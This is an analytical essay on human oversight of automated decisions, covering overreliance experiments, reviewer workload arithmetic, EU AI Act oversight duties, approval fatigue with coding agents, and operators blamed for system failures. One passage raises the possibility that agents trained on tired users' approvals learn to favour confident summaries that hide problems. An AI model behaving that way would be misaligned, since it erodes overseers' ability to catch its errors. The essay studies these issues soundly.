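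Process accountability also depends on what the audience measures. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, asked 220 Americans to identify 50 blurred images. In each round they gave their own answer, then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. They received a $5 bonus if their final answer was right in one randomly chosen round, and everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to hear the result. Almog told half of them that the person on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average.

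The review did not affect anyone's pay, and the instructions did not suggest that using the AI was good or bad. People who expected the review still used the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. They also reported more discomfort about the call. They seem to have given up correct answers because they guessed that the reviewer would think less of them for relying on the AI.

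This is the opposite of automation bias, and it could easily happen at work. A bank that wants proof of human judgement might track how often officers override the credit model, which would give them a reason to override it occasionally even when it was right. Where managers are enthusiastic about AI, the same pressure could lead people to follow the system too often. Almog expects people to care more about their image among colleagues than in a two-minute call with a stranger, which is plausible, though he did not test it.

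### Pay, feedback and newer AI systems

Experiments with money come closer to personal exposure, since participants can gain or lose by their answers. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from a model of when a rational person will accept an AI's answer without working on the problem themselves:

A ≥ P − k / (R + L)

A is the AI's chance of being right, P is the person's chance of being right if they do the work, and k is the cost of that work. R is the reward for a correct decision and L is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose an officer who reads the whole file is right 90 per cent of the time, and the effort of reading it costs $15. If R and L add up to $100, the officer will accept the AI's recommendation whenever the AI is at least 75 per cent accurate. Raising the total to $1,000 increases the threshold to 88.5 per cent. In this model, exposure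 reduces overreliance by increasing L, but some overreliance remains as long as k is above zero.

A bonus for people who do the work themselves and get it right can remove the rest. In the example it would have to be about $16.67, because an officer who earns it nine times out of ten would then recover the $15 on average. Holstein and colleagues tested this idea with 180 people who classified 30 distorted images. All three groups could earn at most £1.80:

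| Group | Pay for a correct answer | Extra pay for solving it independently |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | £0.06 | None |
| Fixed bonus | £0.03 | £0.03 on every image |
| Targeted bonus | £0.03 | £0.06, but only where the AI had low confidence |

The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved the combined performance of person and AI. The fixed bonus led people to sacrifice accuracy for the extra money. This difference also matters for officers' exposure to penalties, because a penalty that applies equally to every file does not help an officer decide which files deserve attention. A developer can help the officer choose only if the model's confidence scores are reliable. If the model is confident when it is wrong, its scores would direct attention away from its errors.

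Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot that they had secretly set up to be right on some problems and wrong on others. In their third experiment, with 450 participants, one group received $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each answer whether it was right. When people in this group consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed its correct answers more often (92.2 per cent compared with 87.6 per cent), so they had not simply become more suspicious.

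This is the most encouraging of the newer results, but people with a reason to be careful still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they requested from the chatbot. With a faulty chatbot available, 45.5 per cent of their answers were correct, against 64.2 per cent when they worked without one. The experiment also does not show how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the immediate feedback. Such feedback reveals that the chatbot makes mistakes, much like the warning that increased checking in Kupfer and colleagues' hiring task. A loan officer who learns about a bad loan a year later, and never learns about a wrongful refusal, has the incentive but not the immediate feedback.

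Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested small gains and losses without such feedback. They asked people six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and used a language model that almost always got them wrong. In the versions with money at stake, people gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer. The table gives results from two of the experiments, with 843 and 853 participants, in which the questions came with reminders of the payment rule.

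| Condition | Declined, no money at stake | Declined, money at stake | Correct, no money at stake | Correct, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no AI | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| First experiment, AI on request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Second experiment, no AI | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| Second experiment, AI answer always shown | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Money made people somewhat more careful with the AI. In the experiment where they had to ask for its answer, people with money at stake asked on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for people without. They also got more questions right and declined to answer slightly more often. But they still declined far less often than people who had neither money at stake nor access to the AI. In an earlier version that also asked about confidence, average confidence among people with no money at stake rose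 from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 when the AI was available, even though its advice was wrong.

An operator's willingness to decline to decide matters because the best response to a doubtful case is often to pass it to someone else or ask for more information. An operator who feels sure that a wrong score is right has no reason to do either, however much they would lose by being wrong.

These figures come from questions that Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose because their model nearly always got them wrong, though stronger models answered many of them correctly. They did not test an AI that is usually right, or record whether people who rejected the model's advice looked for the answer elsewhere. The possible winnings of $0.60 were more than the basic payment of £0.30, but trivial compared with a job or a licence. Marcoccia and colleagues say they do not know whether larger or reputational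 stakes would have a bigger effect.

Paying people for accuracy does not always reduce overreliance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment in which human raters worked with different kinds of AI assistance and some could earn a bonus for accuracy. The bonus did not increase overall accuracy, with or without assistance, and did not appear to reduce overreliance, though it did seem to improve performance on harder examples. A bonus cannot do much for people who are already trying or who do not know how to tell a good answer from a bad one.

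The newer experiments therefore partly support the older ones. People can become more critical of an AI when accuracy matters to them, but many still accept wrong advice, and the result depends on exactly what the experimenter rewards or observes. The comparison is limited because these experiments vary pay, feedback and observation, and none of them makes a participant legally liable or puts a named person's career at risk.

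### From the laboratory to work

Accountability is unusually easy to notice in a laboratory, because the task is short, the experimenter is close by, and errors are common. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid failed about once every five and a half minutes. A loan officer who handles forty files a day with a model that is wrong once in a thousand files will meet one error about every 25 working days. If the officer catches none of these errors and the bank traces one in twenty back to the officer, the officer will have to answer for one about every two years.

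It is hard for the officer to stay alert for something so rare, and each unread file that causes no trouble makes the next one seem safer to skip. Shaw and Nave's participants, by contrast, found out at once when they had accepted a wrong answer. Their improvement may not predict well the effect of a lawsuit that arrives three years after the decision.

On the other hand, losing a career is far worse than losing ten cents, and people think about their work between tasks. They can learn better ways of checking, ask colleagues for help or refuse to use a tool they distrust, which they can't do during an hour in a laboratory. Small laboratory effects could therefore understate the effect of serious exposure over several years. The results for pilots suggest that exposure may also have the most effect on the people who need it least.

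One way to narrow the gap is to make errors at work more frequent and reveal them sooner. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that organisations deliberately add errors to a decision system and point out any that people miss. A bank could plant one false recommendation among each officer's forty daily files, tell the officer that afternoon whether they caught it, and make sure that no real customer's application depended on the result. It could also vary what officers stand to lose for missing one, to measure directly whether having more to lose makes them catch more.

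## Whether an exposed reviewer can catch errors at speed

To catch a wrong decision, a reviewer needs information from outside the system, the skill to judge it, enough time, and the authority to stop the decision. A threat of dismissal provides none of these. It might lead a loan officer to ask for more time or better training, but the bank decides whether to provide them.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of human oversight into five groups: faults in the machine, the workflow, the interface and the human reviewer, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Personal exposure mainly affects the human reviewer. It may reduce inattention, but it could easily increase stress, which the paper also lists as a human failure.

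### What a reviewer needs

A loan officer who sees only a score has nothing to compare it with. Even a reviewer who can see the evidence may give the system too much credit. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites a live facial recognition system in London, where police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Green also cites experiments in which explanations of the output led people to trust wrong recommendations more. An explanation comes from the same system as the score, so unlike a payslip, it is not an independent check.

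Skill is a problem because a bank usually adopts a model that predicts defaults better than its officers do, and then asks those officers to find the model's mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". She also noted that people who supervise a machine get less practice at the task themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects evidence that long use of AI weakens the skills that supervision requires. Some of this evidence consists of self-reports and early studies, so the size of the loss at work is uncertain. The paper recommends that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI.

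Chiodo and colleagues describe a fatal crash in March 2018 in which an Uber test car warned its human driver only 0.2 seconds before impact, roughly a human reaction time. The car's software had detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to recognise her as one. The driver had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone, after 19 minutes in which the car had needed nothing from them. A driver watching the road might have prevented the crash, but one who relied on the warning could not have, regardless of the personal consequences they faced.

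An officer may have the authority to override decisions but find it hard to use because their manager treats every override as a delay. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that employers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny, and that nobody review an approval they benefit from. The power to override one case is also not enough when a flaw affects many. An officer who notices that the model misreads short credit histories needs some way to suspend those refusals, or they will have to find the same mistake again in each new file.

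### The arithmetic of speed

The numbers in this example are assumptions. A large lender makes 6,000 automated decisions a day, and 2 per cent of them, or 120, are wrong. It has 20 reviewers, each with 360 minutes a day for reviewing. If they review every decision, they have 72 seconds for each. Suppose they catch 10 per cent of the errors at this speed, which is 12 a day.

The lender could instead send its reviewers only the riskiest tenth of cases, which would give them 12 minutes for each one. If those 600 cases contain 60 per cent of the errors and the reviewers catch half of those, they find 36 errors, three times as many as before. The lender would need 200 reviewers to spend 12 minutes on every case.

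| Arrangement | Reviewers | Time per case reviewed | Errors among cases reviewed | Errors caught | Errors missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick review of every case | 20 | 72 seconds | 120 | 12 | 108 |
| Slow review of the riskiest tenth | 20 | 12 minutes | 72 | 36 | 84 |
| Slow review of every case | 200 | 12 minutes | 120 | 60 | 60 |

The last row assumes that reviewers also catch half of the errors in low-risk cases, which may be optimistic.

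Personal exposure would have to triple the catch rate at 72 seconds, from 10 to 30 per cent, to do as well as the selective review. That seems a lot to expect from fear alone when the reviewer has no time to open the attachments.

Selective review works only if the lender can tell which cases are risky. With these catch rates, the chosen tenth must contain more than 20 per cent of the errors for reviewers to catch more than they would with a quick look at every case. A tenth chosen at random would contain 12 errors, and the reviewers would catch six. With a ranking based on unreliable confidence scores, they could catch even fewer.

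Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. If they quickly review every decision and wrongly reverse 1 per cent of the 5,880 correct ones, they create about 59 new errors and remove 12. At the same rate, selective review creates about five and removes 36. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the quick review does more harm than good once reviewers reverse more than about one in 500 correct decisions.

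The choice of arrangement also changes what a reviewer might have to answer for. Under quick review, each reviewer signs 300 decisions a day and misses between five and six errors. A bank that disciplined people for such errors would have grounds to discipline every reviewer every day, so who was disciplined would depend mostly on which errors came to light. Under selective review, each reviewer misses about two errors a day in the files they read. Another 48 pass without any reviewer seeing them, and it makes sense for whoever decided which cases to skip to answer for those.

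The assumed 10 per cent catch rate is close to one measured in a different kind of work. Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask its user to approve each command before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers in which one approval request per session contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked it. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. If the lender's reviewers tired in the same way, they would make most of their 300 daily decisions while catching very few errors.

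Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with its own automated check, so it had an interest in a low number. The testers worked in a test environment, with no code of their own at risk. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. The study therefore shows how poor routine approval can be, but not how much better it would be if reviewers had something to lose from a mistake.

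Anthropic also reports that ordinary users approve 97 per cent of requests to run a command but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. This suggests that people think harder about a few large choices than about many small ones. But users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the higher rejection rate does not prove that they find more errors.

### What human-oversight policies assume

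Green reviewed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He found three approaches:

- Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, which leaves the loophole of the nominal reviewer.
- Fourteen emphasised human discretion, usually the freedom to override the algorithm.
- Seven required "meaningful" human involvement. None of them defined it precisely, but they suggested that the reviewer should be able to disagree, understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information.

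Green's main objection to the second approach is that people with discretion often use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised the number of people in detention. Judges also often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score. The extra detentions may have been defensive, since a released defendant's crime can damage a judge's reputation but a needless detention goes unnoticed. If so, giving judges more personal blame for such crimes would make the overrides worse.

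The third approach works little better in his account. Training and explicit instructions to verify do not remove automation bias, as Skitka also found in flight experiments. People who see a risk score also tend to give risk more weight relative to other considerations, often without noticing. A judge could therefore read the whole file and sincerely believe the decision was independent, even though the score had influenced it.

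He also finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the tool's errors, and upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But if a score is not allowed to change a sentence, judges have no reason to consult it, and if it is allowed to, the court needed evidence that judges can tell good scores from bad ones.

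Some of the evidence is more favourable to human reviewers. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also thinks better design could help, for example by asking people for a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's. His survey shows that governments have rarely checked whether the oversight they require works, and that researchers who have looked mostly found poor results, but it does not show that oversight is impossible.

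### Attribution against explanation

Chiodo and colleagues make the vague idea of a human in the loop more precise by borrowing from computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. They describe the software as a machine that can pause, put a question to an "oracle" and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is the human, who need not be right. A question is "real" if different answers leave the machine with different sets of possible outputs. The option to stop the machine does not count. This gives three main arrangements:

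| Arrangement | Real questions to the human | Example with a route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None: the human can only let the process continue or stop it | The driver accepts or rejects one route |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end, and the answer becomes the output | The driver chooses from several routes |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | The driver and the planner work out the trip together |

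The classification does not match the usual labels. A loan officer who must approve every decision is in the loop, but is a trivial monitor if the only alternative is to halt the application. An officer who can replace a refusal with a loan performs an endpoint action, though even an endpoint action can be a formality. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency, in which people formally made the final decision but the court treated the process as automated.

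They favour involved interaction because each question shows the human something about what the machine is doing and gives them a chance to correct it. Involved interaction can also make a large choice manageable. Twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one option from more than a million, which is more than anyone could read through in a list at the end.

But the more involved an operator's interaction with a system is, the harder it is to say who caused a bad result. If a loan officer and a model exchange twenty questions and answers before a loan is refused, the bank may have a complete record and still not know which answer mattered. If the officer only clicks "approve", the bank can easily identify that click, but the officer has little insight into how the model reached its recommendation. Chiodo and colleagues call this an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a system and attributing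 responsibility.

This is a problem for personal exposure, which is easiest to enforce against the reviewers who have the least information. "Unavoidable" may be too strong, though. A bank could change one of the officer's answers, rerun the model and see whether the outcome changes, at least if the model gives consistent results. Chiodo and colleagues derive their categories by reasoning about how such systems work, and do not measure how many errors people catch in each. Their argument that involved interaction is safer is plausible, but it still needs testing.

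### Reviewing agents that take many steps

An AI agent makes the problem harder because a wrong step can do damage before there is a final result to review. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent may delete files or send out private data along the way. The user is also expected to supervise the agent by following its plans, tool choices and reasoning, which it produces faster than anyone can read. Many users end up approving one request after another without paying attention, a habit known as approval fatigue.

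Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these shortcuts could also affect later versions of the agent. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the training will favour confident summaries over ones that make problems easy to find. They do not show that this has happened.

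Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking people to record their own view before they see the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, and requiring approval only for actions that need human judgement. The last two resemble the lender's selective review. Like Kupfer and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors, and they would give a reviewer who misses one a break or retraining. An employer could use the same data to punish reviewers, and they acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that can serve other purposes.

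They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and the user must follow its plan as it unfolds. Some users seem to adapt in unhelpful ways. According to Anthropic's figures, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point turned off approval requests altogether or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files.

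*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what happens in a real organisation. It covers a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

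The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounts for only part of this increase. He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI increased output by a factor of 1.46, based on comparing each developer's output before and after adopting AI and allowing for company-wide changes. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact effect is uncertain.

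The number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of 1.5, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

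Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that roughly nine times as many pull requests received no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. Since reviewers had more to read but didn't comment more often, many of the extra approvals probably involved little checking, though a reviewer can read carefully and approve without comment.

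The measures of quality did not clearly worsen. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. These results could support the view that the old reviews were excessive, though the measures miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out such problems. They also did not study what reviewers stood to lose, so the case shows how a company responded when its reviewers had too much work, but not whether greater exposure would have made them more careful.

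*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds a similar pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no detectable use of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed them. For people who operate fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent. The rate for such operators was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so part of the difference reflects who they are or what they work on.

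### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the developer, which it calls the "provider", and the deployer. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems
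- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The developer can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. An exception is possible in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

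The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a risk, according to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024). Neither article puts a duty on the employee doing the review. A bank could still discipline a loan officer under its own employment rules for missing an error.

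These requirements cover information, skill and authority fairly directly, but they leave a gap on time. Neither article sets a minimum number of minutes for a case or a maximum caseload, and the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 26* leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the developer's oversight measures. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but a lender that gave trained reviewers 72 seconds a case could reply that the Act sets no minimum time.

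The duty concerning automation bias is also weaker than it looks. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the uneven division of responsibility between developers and deployers, and argues that the focus on developers does not properly address design and context as causes of the bias. A requirement about what a reviewer is aware of is also hard to enforce. A developer can warn the lender's staff about automation bias, but cannot control how many files the lender gives them.

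These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and the later one to AI in regulated products. Until then, deployers can keep using high-risk systems, subject to other laws such as data protection rules.

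### Whether slowing down is the point

A supporter of mandatory sign-off can accept nearly all of this evidence and still defend the rule. If 20 people cannot properly review 6,000 decisions a day, the lender should not be making that many with so few reviewers. It could hire 180 more, cut its volume to 600 decisions a day, or buy a system whose output is quicker to check. On this view, the delay is a benefit of the rule because it lasts until the lender can review what it deploys, and personal exposure helps by giving reviewers a reason to refuse to sign files they have not read.

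The cost of slowly reviewing every case may be reasonable where errors do serious harm. If a reviewer costs $300 a day, slow review of every case costs $54,000 a day more than selective review, because it requires 180 more reviewers. It catches 24 more errors, at $2,250 each, which is far less than the $40,000 of harm from a wrong decision in the earlier small-business example. This calculation assumes that reviewers with 12 minutes per case rarely overturn correct decisions. The same expense would be much harder to justify for an error that costs a customer $50.

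A signature takes only a few seconds, so requiring one for every decision slows the lender down only if someone refuses to sign, and a reviewer who refuses may lose their job to someone who will. The company in He and colleagues' study kept up its pace partly by letting AI review and approve some changes. A strict sign-off rule would have prohibited that, but it would not have prevented the silent approvals.

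Delaying an automated system also harms people if the existing process makes more errors. If the lender's officers got 4 per cent of decisions wrong without the model, keeping the old process would mean 240 errors a day, twice as many as the model makes with no review. Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can be more accurate than public servants, though he also describes government algorithms with very high error rates. The case for waiting therefore depends on how well people decide without the system, as well as how well they review its decisions.

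Green demands evidence before adoption, which comes closest to a rule that would slow deployment for the right reason, although he rejects human sign-off as the main safeguard. A regulator could require the lender's reviewers to catch, say, half of a set of planted errors at the caseload they would have in practice. If they managed this with 30 files a day but not with 300, the lender would have to limit each reviewer to 30 a day.

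## When blame falls on people without control

A lender can give each reviewer 300 files a day and still discipline one who signs a bad decision. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when complex automated systems fail, the nearest operator often takes most of the blame, even though designers, managers and regulators had as much control or more.

### How an operator becomes a crumple zone

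Her argument has four steps:

1. Automation spreads control over many people, most of whom are far away when something goes wrong.
2. Formal responsibility stays with the operator. American aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, though software now does much of the flying.
3. The system hands control back in the situations it cannot handle. These are often the hardest ones, and they come after long quiet periods that leave the operator inattentive or out of practice.
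4. After an accident, journalists and officials look for what the operator did wrong, while the machine appears sound because it met its specification.

Autopilot certification shows how blame can fall on people without control. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The certificate does not cover how well pilots and software work together, so if a pilot fails to recover in that time, the failure can only be recorded as the pilot's.

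Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let more water drain away. Backup pipes were blocked because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

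Managers at Three Mile Island had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that workers were trying to clear when the accident began, and had told staff to test valves in ways that saved time and money. But within two weeks of the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it mainly on human error. A presidential commission described problems throughout the plant, but it also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

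Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. One of the pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. At extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which came back whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. Neither pilot could feel through his controls what the other was doing. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

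The accident reports, headlines and certification rules are good evidence that design and management contributed to both accidents, and that early coverage focused on operators. Elish's claim that blaming operators protects the technology is an interpretation. Two famous accidents cannot show how often this happens, and she gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. She suggests this was partly because months of inquiry preceded the publicity, and partly because the technicians could not see the malfunction.

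Elish writes about public perceptions, not legal liability. She does not describe any penalty for the operators at Three Mile Island, and the Air France pilots died in the crash, so her cases are better evidence about reputation than about fines or lost licences. Blaming the operators at Three Mile Island also did not stop everyone from looking at the design, since one of the commission's central recommendations was to pay more attention to how people interact with the controls.

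### The crash in Tempe

Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel of a self-driving test car, monitor its systems and take over in an emergency. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian and warned Vasquez too late for her to react.

The local police chief soon told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Television stations repeatedly showed a video of Vasquez looking down, then looking up and gasping. She told investigators that she had been watching the screen of the self-driving system. Police concluded that she had been streaming a television show on her phone, and that she could have stopped in time if she had been watching the road.

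The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, published its final report in November 2019. The Board gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. But it found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about the complacency such work produces. Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and Elish cites an expectation that it would have stopped the car before it reached Herzberg. The Board listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk as other contributing factors.

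In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash and sold its self-driving business in 2020, but no executive or engineer faced a criminal charge.

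Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone. She had more control than the term suggests, since an attentive driver could have braked. The stronger complaint is that the people who removed the second operator and disabled the brakes did not have to answer for those choices in a criminal court. The case also gives little support to deterrence. Vasquez already risked prosecution and her own safety, and she still looked away, though one crash cannot show how many other drivers the same risks kept alert.

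### How potential jurors divide the fault

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery tested whether ordinary people blame the human too much when a machine hands over control, a tendency he calls "fumble bias". In his main driving experiment, 30 Americans eligible for jury service read 16 short accounts of crashes that happened after a car's AI told the driver to take over. The accounts varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the conditions were, and how long the driver had been in control before the crash.

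Participants marked who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 for equal fault. The average was 12.5. Two more groups of 30 chose between the driver and the AI's developers (average 12.5) or between the driver and the company that created the AI (average 15.4).

These averages exaggerate the unfairness. In eight of the sixteen accounts the driver had been in control for at least ten minutes, and most people would reasonably blame a driver who hits another car an hour after taking over. The accounts set in heavy rain give a better idea of how much time mattered:

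| Time between handover and crash | Driver or AI | Driver or developers | Driver or company |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Just moments", after hours of automated driving | 27 | 36 | 33 |
| One minute, on a short trip | 18 | 27 | 26 |
| One hour, on a long trip | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Average of all sixteen accounts | 13 | 12 | 15 |

Participants still put most of the fault on a driver who had only moments to act, which supports Elish's concern. But they blamed that driver much less than one who had an hour. When the alternative was to blame the developers, the result was no longer significantly different from equal blame after Avery corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants were also not told what the driver did wrong, if anything, so they had little basis for their judgments.

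Avery's second set of experiments offers a better comparison. He told 130 people about a judge who followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would arguably have been more usual. The defendant, a Black man, could not pay and spent significant time in jail on charges that did not hold up. Researchers later concluded that racial bias might have affected the decision. Half the participants read that the recommendation came from an AI, and half that it came from a human expert. Participants blamed the judge somewhat more for following the AI than for following the human expert. On a blame scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert.

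Avery thinks this is because people look for someone capable of moral wrongdoing, and most do not see a machine that way. Participants did tend to assign more fault to whoever they thought had more moral capacity. But this explanation does not fully account for the driving results, since developers are people too. He suggests that developers seem too distant from the accident, and that people would have to blame the AI before they thought of blaming its makers.

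Explaining the operator's difficulties can change these judgements. In a follow-up with 80 people, half also read that AI systems often set people up to fail and that this judge was very unlikely to have caught the mistake. They averaged 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others. A defence lawyer might get a similar effect from an expert witness, but in a real trial the other side would dispute how hard the mistake was to catch, and jurors would discuss the evidence together.

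### How misplaced blame makes systems less safe

People who expect blame have a reason to hide their mistakes. Hirvonen (2023), in *Just accountability structures*, cites research on British train companies where a culture of blame made frontline staff reluctant to report problems to their superiors. Almost all of the staff wanted a confidential reporting system. She also cites a claim from medicine that doctors will not discuss errors openly if disclosing them is likely to lead to a lawsuit.

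Underreporting can greatly delay the discovery of a flaw. Suppose a bank's credit model wrongly refuses 30 customers a month, loan officers later recognise each mistake, and the bank investigates after three reports. If officers fear discipline and report only 5 per cent of the mistakes, the third report comes after about two months and 60 wrongful refusals. If they report half, it comes after about six days and six wrongful refusals.

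Blame can also end an investigation too early. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker, whose work Hirvonen draws on, criticises organisations that deal only with the first part they can connect to a failure, often a person. If a bank fires an officer for signing a bad refusal, the next officer will get the same model and the same caseload.

When the operator takes the blame, the developer has less reason to improve the product. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, a developer that pays no damages spends nothing on hidden improvements to reliability. Public blame can have a similar effect if buyers conclude that the operator was careless and the system was fine. Avery argues that if fault stays with drivers, car manufacturers are under less pressure to make handovers safer.

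### What aviation does about honest mistakes

Aviation authorities have tried to solve the reporting problem by giving up some of their power to punish. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff, and it removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

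In 2001, Denmark passed a law shielding aviation staff from punishment if they reported incidents. By the figures usually quoted, reports from air traffic controllers then rose from about 15 a year to more than 900. This rough comparison suggests that fear had suppressed many reports. It does not prove that accidents became rarer, and the effect on safety is hard to isolate because aircraft and training were also improving while protected reporting spread.

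Safety researchers call the wider approach "just culture". People can report honest errors without punishment but remain answerable for reckless or deliberate conduct. A 2014 EU aviation regulation protects staff from adverse treatment based on what they report. The exceptions are wilful misconduct, and a "manifest, severe and serious disregard" of an obvious risk together with a profound failure of professional responsibility. By that standard, a reviewer who misses a forged payslip in a 72-second check has probably made an honest error, but one who has time to read the files and approves a whole batch unopened may not have. The distinction depends heavily on who draws it, since a manager who set an impossible caseload has an interest in calling the resulting errors reckless.

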